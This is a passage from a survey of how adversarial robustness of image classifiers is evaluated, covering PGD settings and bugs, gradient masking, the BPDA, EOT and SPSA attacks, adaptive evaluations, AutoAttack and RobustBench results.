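With p = 0.1, a single run succeeds 10% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds is 88%. With p = 0.01, that chance falls to 18%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 runs. The first few restarts therefore break most of the images that are easy to break, and later ones break fewer and fewer new images.

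Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% against one 40-step run of PGD. Using 20 runs lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, and using 100 steps lowered it by 1.4. Both changes together lowered it to 89.3%.

Gowal and colleagues took the same approach much further. On the network from the public MNIST challenge, a tuned PGD attack with 50 runs of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 89.03%. With 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps, it reduced accuracy to 88.21%, which is 0.82 percentage points lower but took 360 times as much computation.

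On CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, while the MultiTargeted attack continued to find failures that PGD had missed. They suggest tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single run first, then using any remaining computation for restarts.

### Errors that make an attack fail silently

Pintor and colleagues found a fault that several libraries shared. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last point of each run, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not. The evaluator would count such an image as robust, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. AttackBench later measured large differences between implementations of the same attack.

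Failing to store the best point found so far matters most when the loss is so irregular that the attack keeps moving in and out of the region where the model is wrong. On one defence of this kind, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. A different attack, on a detector of Windows malware, did the same for 12% of the programs. A few lines of code fix this. AutoAttack has a related fault. It returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, which spoils any later test of its output on another model.

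Another error was to leave out the sign operation. Yu and colleagues tested a detector with their own version of PGD, which multiplied the step size by the raw gradient. If a pixel's gradient is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.01, each step moves the pixel by 0.000001. After 50 steps it has moved less than 0.2% of the allowed 0.031. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and doubled the steps to 100, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

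They found the same omission in the evaluation of deep neural rejection, the detector on which the ratio loss had failed. Four of them had helped develop the detector, which nobody had broken before. An attack with more steps and a loss that steered it away from the rejection class cut the detector's accuracy from 75% to 3%.

The sign operation is part of the update rule, so these are errors in the optimiser. They are consistent with the finding that well-tuned optimisers give similar results. They also show that an iterative attack can be almost useless if its step size doesn't suit its update rule, as happened when Yang and colleagues used Adam under an ℓ2 budget.

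### How the effects compare

| Change to the attack | Tested on | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steps instead of fixed ones | 43 networks (average) | 54.84% → 54.00% |
| DLR loss instead of cross-entropy | The same 43 networks | 54.00% → 48.53% |
| 20 runs instead of one | Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 93.2% → 90.4% |
| 100 steps instead of ten | Pang and colleagues' ensemble | 48% → 0% |
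| Sign restored, steps doubled | Yu and colleagues' detector | 77% → 1% |
| DLR loss instead of cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues' 2020 network | 89.48% → 0.49% |

The last three rows are not typical. Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original evaluations others had already shown to be wrong, and the final row is the most extreme case in Croce and Hein's collection. Pintor and colleagues used only 100 images per test, so their figures can be off by up to ten points, though this hardly matters when accuracy falls to almost zero. On networks with standard adversarial training, a better loss or more restarts usually lowers measured accuracy by a few points at most.

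Evaluators don't know in advance which kind of network they have. If the defence flattens the gradient or slows the attack down, all of its apparent robustness can come from using the wrong loss or too few steps. An iterative attack can therefore badly overestimate robustness even if Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's claim about optimisers is right.

One PGD test left Pang and colleagues' ensemble with 48% accuracy, and another left it with 0%. Readers therefore need to know the attack's settings and which version of which program ran it, not just that PGD was used. The most useful addition is the result of a second run with twice as many steps and a different loss, because it gives some idea of how much further the accuracy might fall.

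## Defences that passed PGD and were then broken

Even with careful settings, PGD fails if the gradient doesn't lead towards adversarial examples. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD was one of the first on which it failed for this reason.

### Mądry and colleagues' own network

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and also tested it against ℓ2 changes. PGD found few adversarial examples, even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. In an early version of their paper, they took this as evidence of significant resistance to ℓ2 attacks. In a later version, they pointed out that changes of that size can alter which digit the image shows, so the network was unlikely to be that robust.

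Attacks that don't use gradients revealed the error. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted label. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only moves that leave it misclassified. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

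| Attack | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 48% | 96% |
| Many gradient steps (BIM) | 13% | 88% |
| BIM with estimated gradients | 37% | 88% |
| Images made on another network | 14% | 94% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Best of all ℓ2 attacks for each image | 8% | 35% |

BIM is stronger than the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network, but it overstates the defended network's robust accuracy by at least 53 percentage points.

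Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer hides the gradient. The layer had learned to threshold pixel values, which erases small changes. Suppose a unit responds only when a pixel exceeds 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't activate it from a black pixel, but an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can turn two black pixels fully white, a distance of about 1.41. The gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't direct PGD towards the larger change that would help. Estimating the gradient from small changes to each pixel has the same weakness, which may be why an attack that did so left accuracy at 88%.

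The network's ℓ∞ result held up much better. All of Schott and colleagues' ℓ∞ attacks together left 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3, close to the earlier PGD result. Their figures also show some benefit in the ℓ2 norm, where the median distance to an adversarial example was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for an undefended network, although they concluded that the two were equally easy to fool. The network did worse than the undefended one in the ℓ0 norm, where changing at most 12 pixels reduced its accuracy to zero and the undefended network's to 19%.

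### Nine defences from one conference

This network masked its gradients by accident, as a side effect of training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They described three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** occur when part of the defence has no useful derivative, or when numerical errors make the gradient wrong.
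- **Stochastic gradients** occur when the defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice may mislead the attacker about the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or becomes enormous.

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen.

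| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
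| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The last two defences kept roughly the accuracy their developers had claimed, and both use adversarial training.

Only some of these failures count against PGD. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested with just one gradient step. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures an input's distance from its neighbours, was intended as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. It failed even against high-confidence adversarial examples made without any knowledge of the detector. Thermometer encoding, by contrast, had withstood an iterative white-box attack that its developers built for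 it.

### Thermometer encoding and the differentiable stand-in

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wanted to disrupt the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

The encoding changes in jumps. All values between 0.6 and 0.7 share the same code, for example, so the derivative is zero and ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. The developers therefore adapted PGD to search over the codes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, accuracy under this attack was 50%, and it rose to 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training.

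One of their own results should have raised doubts. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%, although the attacker hadn't used the defended network.

Athalye and colleagues used a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It computes the network's answer with the real encoding, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had taken the encoding's place. For the k-th digit, the smooth function is

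min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06 for the first six digits and zero for the other four. The derivative is 1 for the first six and 0 for the rest, so the attack adds up the gradients for the first six digits to decide which way to move the pixel.

| Network | ε | Developers' attack | BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.015 | – | 1% |
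| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |

The last figure is well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one, and the encoding made adversarial training less effective.

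BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent. The attack must also use the real encoding when the network computes its answer. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function for this step as well, the attack became many times less effective.

The stand-in can be even simpler for defences that only clean up the image. JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1 and pass the gradient through unchanged. This worked against several of the input transformations, whose developers had reported more than 60% accuracy for the strongest versions. Some of the transformations were also random, so attacking them required a second technique.

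### Random resizing and averaged gradients

The defence by Xie and colleagues enlarges each ImageNet picture from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then pads it to 331 by 331, placing it at a random position. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a change that fools the network under one combination may fail under another.

The developers had attacked a small set of fixed combinations at once, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the smaller attack overfitted to the combinations it used.

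An attacker doesn't need to try every combination at every step. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices, using the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[loss(t(x))] = E[∇ loss(t(x))]

Here t is one random transformation and E is the average over all of them. At each step, the attack draws a few transformations, averages their gradients and moves the image. It draws new transformations each time to avoid overfitting to a fixed set.

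With EOT, accuracy fell to zero and the network assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs, so the result didn't depend on a lucky run. Against stochastic activation pruning, averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031. They also had to correct a numerical fault in that defence: dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradient explode.

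### Long computations and reparameterisation

PixelDefend tries to remove an adversarial change before classification by searching for a more probable image close to the input. A generative model estimates how probable each image is. A gradient through the whole search is a product of many derivatives. A hundred derivatives of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

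The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and described an attack through the entire defence as impractical. Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the defence by approximating its gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

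They proposed a different remedy for this kind of defence, reparameterisation. Suppose g is the purification step and f the classifier. The attacker finds a differentiable function h that produces only images which g leaves unchanged, so that

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels, and no gradient has to pass through g.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that its generator, a network that draws digits, can produce. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched the generator's own outputs for adversarial examples, and found them. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged and misclassify them, so its accuracy would be zero. But the real defence searches imperfectly and alters even its generator's own images, which made many of the attacks fail. They then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN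 is the one defence they broke only partly, and its remaining robustness comes from this imperfect search.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each conflicts with what a working white-box attack should achieve.

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack could take the same step and then continue, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
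- **An attack without access to the model beats a white-box attack.** Knowing the weights should never hurt the attacker.
- **An attack with no budget fails on some images.** With no limit on the change, accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Trying 100,000 or more random points uses no information about where the model is weak, so a directed search should do better.
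- **A larger budget doesn't increase success.** It permits every change that the smaller budget permits, plus many others.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows why several different checks are necessary. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, many gradient steps did better than one, as expected. The network kept 94% accuracy on attack images made on other networks and 96% under random noise, so neither check revealed a problem. Of the outside attacks in the earlier table, only the Boundary Attack revealed one.

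An evaluator also can't use a warning sign to measure how robust a model is. Thermometer encoding's result under a transfer attack suggested that its true robust accuracy was at most 67%, but BPDA lowered it to 30%.

### Gradient-free attacks as a check

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the model's true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack finds.

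To detect it, they used an attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs:

1. Draw a random list v that contains +1 or −1 for each pixel value.
2. Run the model on x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small distance, and compute the attack's objective f for both.
3. Multiply [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ by v, which gives a rough gradient estimate.
4. Average many such estimates, take a step, project the image back into the budget and repeat.

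An exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, while SPSA measures the effect of a change of finite size. If a threshold lies at 0.7 and a pixel is at 0.68, the exact gradient may be zero, but a trial change of 0.03 crosses the threshold. SPSA would still miss a threshold further away than δ, the size of its trial change. Each estimate also needs two runs of the model, which makes SPSA orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

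Uesato and colleagues tested four defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples from attacks rather than removing them. They also tested adversarial training, which they did not suspect of this. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255 on ImageNet and up to 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy under original kind of test | New attack | Accuracy under new attack |
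|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Random resizing, ImageNet | 36% | Averaged gradients | 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | PGD on the whole defence | 0% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Only JPEG compression and PixelDefend were broken by an attack that doesn't use gradients. The guided denoiser, a network that cleans the image before classification, had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know the defence. Its developers' white-box test used adversarial images generated against the classifier alone. Ordinary PGD broke the defence when run on the denoiser and classifier together, so the earlier test had failed to reveal the weakness because its attack left out the denoiser.

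They also tested PixelDefend's generative model as a detector. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of standard PGD examples. They then added the model's probability estimate to the attack's loss and ran PGD again. The detector caught none of the new images, and the model assigned them even higher probabilities than the originals.

SPSA was weaker than PGD on the adversarially trained network, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, but it supports using PGD on differentiable classifiers. Their SPSA result for PixelDefend was close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues found with BPDA, although the two groups used different versions of the defence. Rough agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that both missed a large share of the adversarial examples.

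### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

The 2018 studies made adaptive attacks, which target the defence under test, a normal part of evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no developers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which were recent work from three leading conferences, although almost all of these defences had already been tested with an adaptive attack.

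In all but one case, the defence's developers acknowledged that the new attack worked, and in the remaining case they didn't reply. Most of the defences added no robustness, and their accuracy fell to that of a baseline model.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients deliberately. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, outputs of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 become 2.0, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the second output to 2.1, the next layer instead receives 0, 2.1 and 0. The gradient computed just before this jump does not reflect it.

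Other developers made subtler mistakes when attacking their own defences. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some chose a loss that could be maximised without producing an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. Others attacked only part of the defence or added unnecessary terms to the loss.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent and a suitable loss, and added complications only when that failed. Against several detectors, they picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until an inner layer of the network produced nearly the same output for both. A detector that examines that layer is then unlikely to flag the altered input.

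Tramèr and colleagues drew one or more lessons about how to attack each of the thirteen defences they studied. For seven, the lessons include changing the objective or making sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack. For five, they include choosing a different attack algorithm or better settings. Those five include Pang and colleagues' ensemble, where ten steps of PGD were too few.

The five cases slightly complicate the claim that the optimiser hardly matters. The lesson covers the number of steps and restarts as well as the update rule. It also covers replacing exact gradients with attacks that use only the model's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues conclude more broadly that no single procedure would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

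### What the repairs had in common

Most of the repairs kept iterative optimisation and changed what it optimised. BPDA supplies a usable gradient, EOT averages over randomness, and reparameterisation changes the variables. In each case the attacker then runs an ordinary iterative attack. The attacks that broke defensive distillation took the same approach. Even SPSA takes repeated steps and projects back into the budget, so it resembles PGD with a different source of gradients. The Boundary Attack is less like PGD but is also iterative.

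These cases fit the view that iterating matters more than the update rule. They also show that running PGD is not enough, because a better update rule would not have fixed a zero gradient or a missing part of the defence.

These cases don't show how often PGD fails. The figure of seven in nine is a complete count for one conference, but it covers only a single year's accepted papers, and some of those defences had never been tested with a proper iterative attack. Uesato and colleagues chose four of their five defences because they expected them to fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and where they expected several to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defence they had selected, which rules out one source of bias, but thirteen deliberately varied cases are not a random sample. Estimating a failure rate would require a random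 sample of defences that had already withstood a carefully run PGD test.

### Reinforcement learning as a defence

New defences still produce the same warning signs. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. Half the time, a class is picked at random according to the network's own probabilities, and otherwise every class is equally likely to be picked. The network receives a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, training a six-layer network this way took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

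The main test was PGD with 250 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 7, which is 14 times the common setting of 0.5. Accuracy under this attack was 5.00% for the ordinary network and 55.77% for the one trained by reinforcement learning, which was about two points less accurate on unaltered images. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference under attack to smaller gradients that keep changing direction. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning network, where each step therefore partly undid the one before.

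Two of the five warning signs appear in their results. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.29%, while white-box PGD in the same comparison reduced it to only 48.84%. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy by only 14 points, from 70.11% to 55.77%. They don't report testing this network with a one-step attack, an unlimited attack or random sampling, which would check for the other three signs.

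Their ℓ∞ results provide a further check on the ℓ2 results. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of at most 8/255 per value has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 includes every such change. The true accuracy at that ℓ2 budget therefore can't be higher than the accuracy measured under the ℓ∞ attack. In every row of the table, the ℓ2 budget likewise includes every change the ℓ∞ budget allows.

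| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 49.28% | 1.0 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 15.76% | 2.0 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

If both tests used the same trained network, its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, and the accuracy measured under the ℓ2 attack was more than 61 points too high. The ℓ∞ attack is also ordinary PGD, so reinforcement learning disrupted one version of PGD and left another almost as effective as before. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network kept 13.35% accuracy, 2.4 points less than the network trained with reinforcement learning.

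The ℓ2 attack itself was probably partly at fault, because it also did badly on networks with no defence. The ordinary six-layer network kept 14.26% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, although ℓ∞ PGD had reduced its accuracy to 0.29% with changes that fit inside that budget. An ordinary ResNet-18, a larger network pretrained on other images, kept 67.61% at a budget of 7. Zou and colleagues attribute the ResNet results to the smoother representations of deeper networks. A simpler explanation is that the attack failed, which an evaluator could test by first trying other step sizes on the undefended networks.

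Zou and colleagues recognise that reinforcement learning alone does not remove adversarial examples. Its advantage nearly disappeared under AutoAttack's version of PGD, where accuracy was 16.71% compared with 15.42% for the ordinary network, and under an attack that uses only the model's outputs (11.96% compared with 11.6%). They still regard the disrupted gradients as a practical benefit because many evaluations use PGD by default. But an attacker can get around the disrupted gradients by training an ordinary network and transferring its adversarial examples.

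Zou and colleagues' stronger claim is that reinforcement learning improves adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 38.49% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone. Under the attack that uses only outputs, the figures were 32.41% and 19.55%. The second comparison is better evidence, because that attack doesn't use gradients and so isn't directly affected by masking them. Even so, the combined network's accuracy was 46.91% under white-box ℓ2 PGD but only 22.56% on transferred examples, so its ℓ2 figures are unreliable too. On CIFAR-100, the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone under AutoAttack's version of PGD (17.95% compared with 19.02%). Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically for networks trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

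## What evaluators use now

Evaluators still run PGD, but the main result reported for a new image defence now usually comes from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD.

### AutoAttack

The 2019 guidelines told evaluators to adjust their attacks to each defence. Croce and Hein found that even developers who tried to follow this advice could end up with a poor evaluation. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without new settings for every defence, and set out to build one whose result would not depend on who ran it. AutoAttack keeps the same settings for every dataset, network and norm. It consists of:

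- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, run once.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss**, run nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, a minimum-distance attack, run against the same nine classes. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and looks for the nearest point across it.
- **Square Attack**, a gradient-free attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It may run the model up to 5,000 times per image.

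Each gradient run has 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, and each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. A tutorial in the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, shows this with only the two Auto-PGD attacks. In the copy on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a defended network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of them and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 of 50, or 52%. Foolbox's PGD with default settings had left 58% correctly classified.

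Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower accuracy than their developers had published. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some developers had used only part of the test set, which might explain small differences but not drops of that size. The remaining model's accuracy differed from the published figure by 0.03 points. Its developers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, so PGD could match AutoAttack on that model, but only with far more computation.

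The next table shows how each component did on its own. The last column gives the largest gap between that component's result and the result of the best single attack on the same model.

| Component | Models with accuracy below the published figure | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
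| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The targeted version of Auto-PGD is usually the strongest single attack, but not always. Square Attack was the best on eight of the nine handwritten-digit networks and tied for best on the ninth. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%.

FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that deliberately makes the network's outputs change abruptly. The two versions of Auto-PGD left 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. All four attacks together, which make up AutoAttack, left 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported by its developers. Further restarts, mostly of Square Attack, later reduced accuracy to 7.40%, so 18.50% was still too high. Croce and Hein had described AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

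### RobustBench

Croce, Hein and six colleagues expanded their first list of AutoAttack results into the RobustBench leaderboard. It accepts a defence only if the network generally has non-zero gradients and classifies images without making random choices or running an optimisation loop. The defences this excludes closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described. The leaderboard is reliable partly because it leaves out these defences, which are the hardest to test.

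These are the leading entries, by best known robust accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Year of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 |

The first row comes from the list as it stood in April 2026, when Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network ranked 79th with 44.04%. The leading network had trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 defended models in these four rankings and found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. The list also omits a vision transformer with a reported accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10.

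RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, so an outside attack can lower a model's position. This has happened to 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking. For 11, the outside attack was Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted, run alongside AutoAttack, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. All 11 are conventional adversarially trained networks, and on such networks a similar gradient attack seems to find few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

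The larger corrections mostly affect networks with unusual parts. Three CIFAR-10 entries and one CIFAR-100 entry extend an existing adversarially trained network with either MeanSparse, which modifies the network's internal features, or a neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
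|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to help when tested with AutoAttack but to hurt when tested with a better attack. The better attacks were familiar ones. Evaluators tested MeanSparse using Auto-PGD with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient, and tested the neural ODE block using adversarial examples made on the original network.

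AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks unreliable. RobustBench shows that warning for the neural ODE block but not for MeanSparse, so a result without the warning can still be unreliable. Which network ranks first also depends on which figure is used. Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures and named the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, although it is second on the leaderboard.

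### How the roles divide

PGD is still used mainly because it takes less time to run than AutoAttack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor to test a single large ImageNet network on 1,000 images. A developer can't do that after every epoch of training. Pan and Yao, for example, used PGD during training and AutoAttack for the final figures.

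PGD can also be good enough for ranking networks. Wang and colleagues ranked 14 defended ImageNet networks with a single run of 50-step PGD and compared the order with AutoAttack's. The two rankings agreed on 88 of 91 pairs (96.7%), even though PGD had twice the perturbation budget. This agreement doesn't show that PGD measured each network's accuracy correctly, and a ranking can still be wrong when one network has an unusual component, as the MeanSparse results show.

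Many developers report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack. It also gives the accuracy when an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of these attacks, and a separate figure for AutoAttack, which it calls the most widely trusted test. FGSM adds little to these results because the iterative attacks are nearly always stronger, but a network that does worse under FGSM than under PGD has probably masked its gradients.

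Evaluators still need adaptive attacks to test defences that purify the image, make random choices or reject suspicious inputs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have broken more than 30 peer-reviewed defences. AutoAttack can handle some randomised defences if it averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein tested nine randomised models this way and found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all nine, by more than 10 percentage points for seven of them. They left FAB out of these tests because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification.

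### Accuracy curves

AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with ensembles of minimum-distance attacks, which measure accuracy at every budget. Their July 2026 method chooses the ensemble automatically. It starts with no attacks and a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model). It then repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the results most per query, until none are left.

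The ensembles were built using 17 defended networks and tested on 13 others. The table compares the largest ensemble, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack at the usual budgets.

| Norm | Networks where the ensemble did at least as well | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

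The ℓ2 result is the strongest, because an ensemble with only 4,000 queries also did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks. Under ℓ∞, the setting for most evaluations, the ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack despite using more computation. AutoAttack used at most about 6,700 queries per image on these networks.

When Scionis and colleagues compared whole curves, their ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under ℓ∞. But AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below those lines.

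Another argument for curves is that rankings change considerably with ε. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places as the budget changed, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two. However, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks under ℓ∞ whose order reversed above the usual budget. Most of the ℓ∞ changes therefore probably happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

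Changing the norm has a much larger effect. One CIFAR-10 network kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. It ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ and in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. RobustBench has no ranking for ℓ1 or ℓ0, so its users would not see this weakness.

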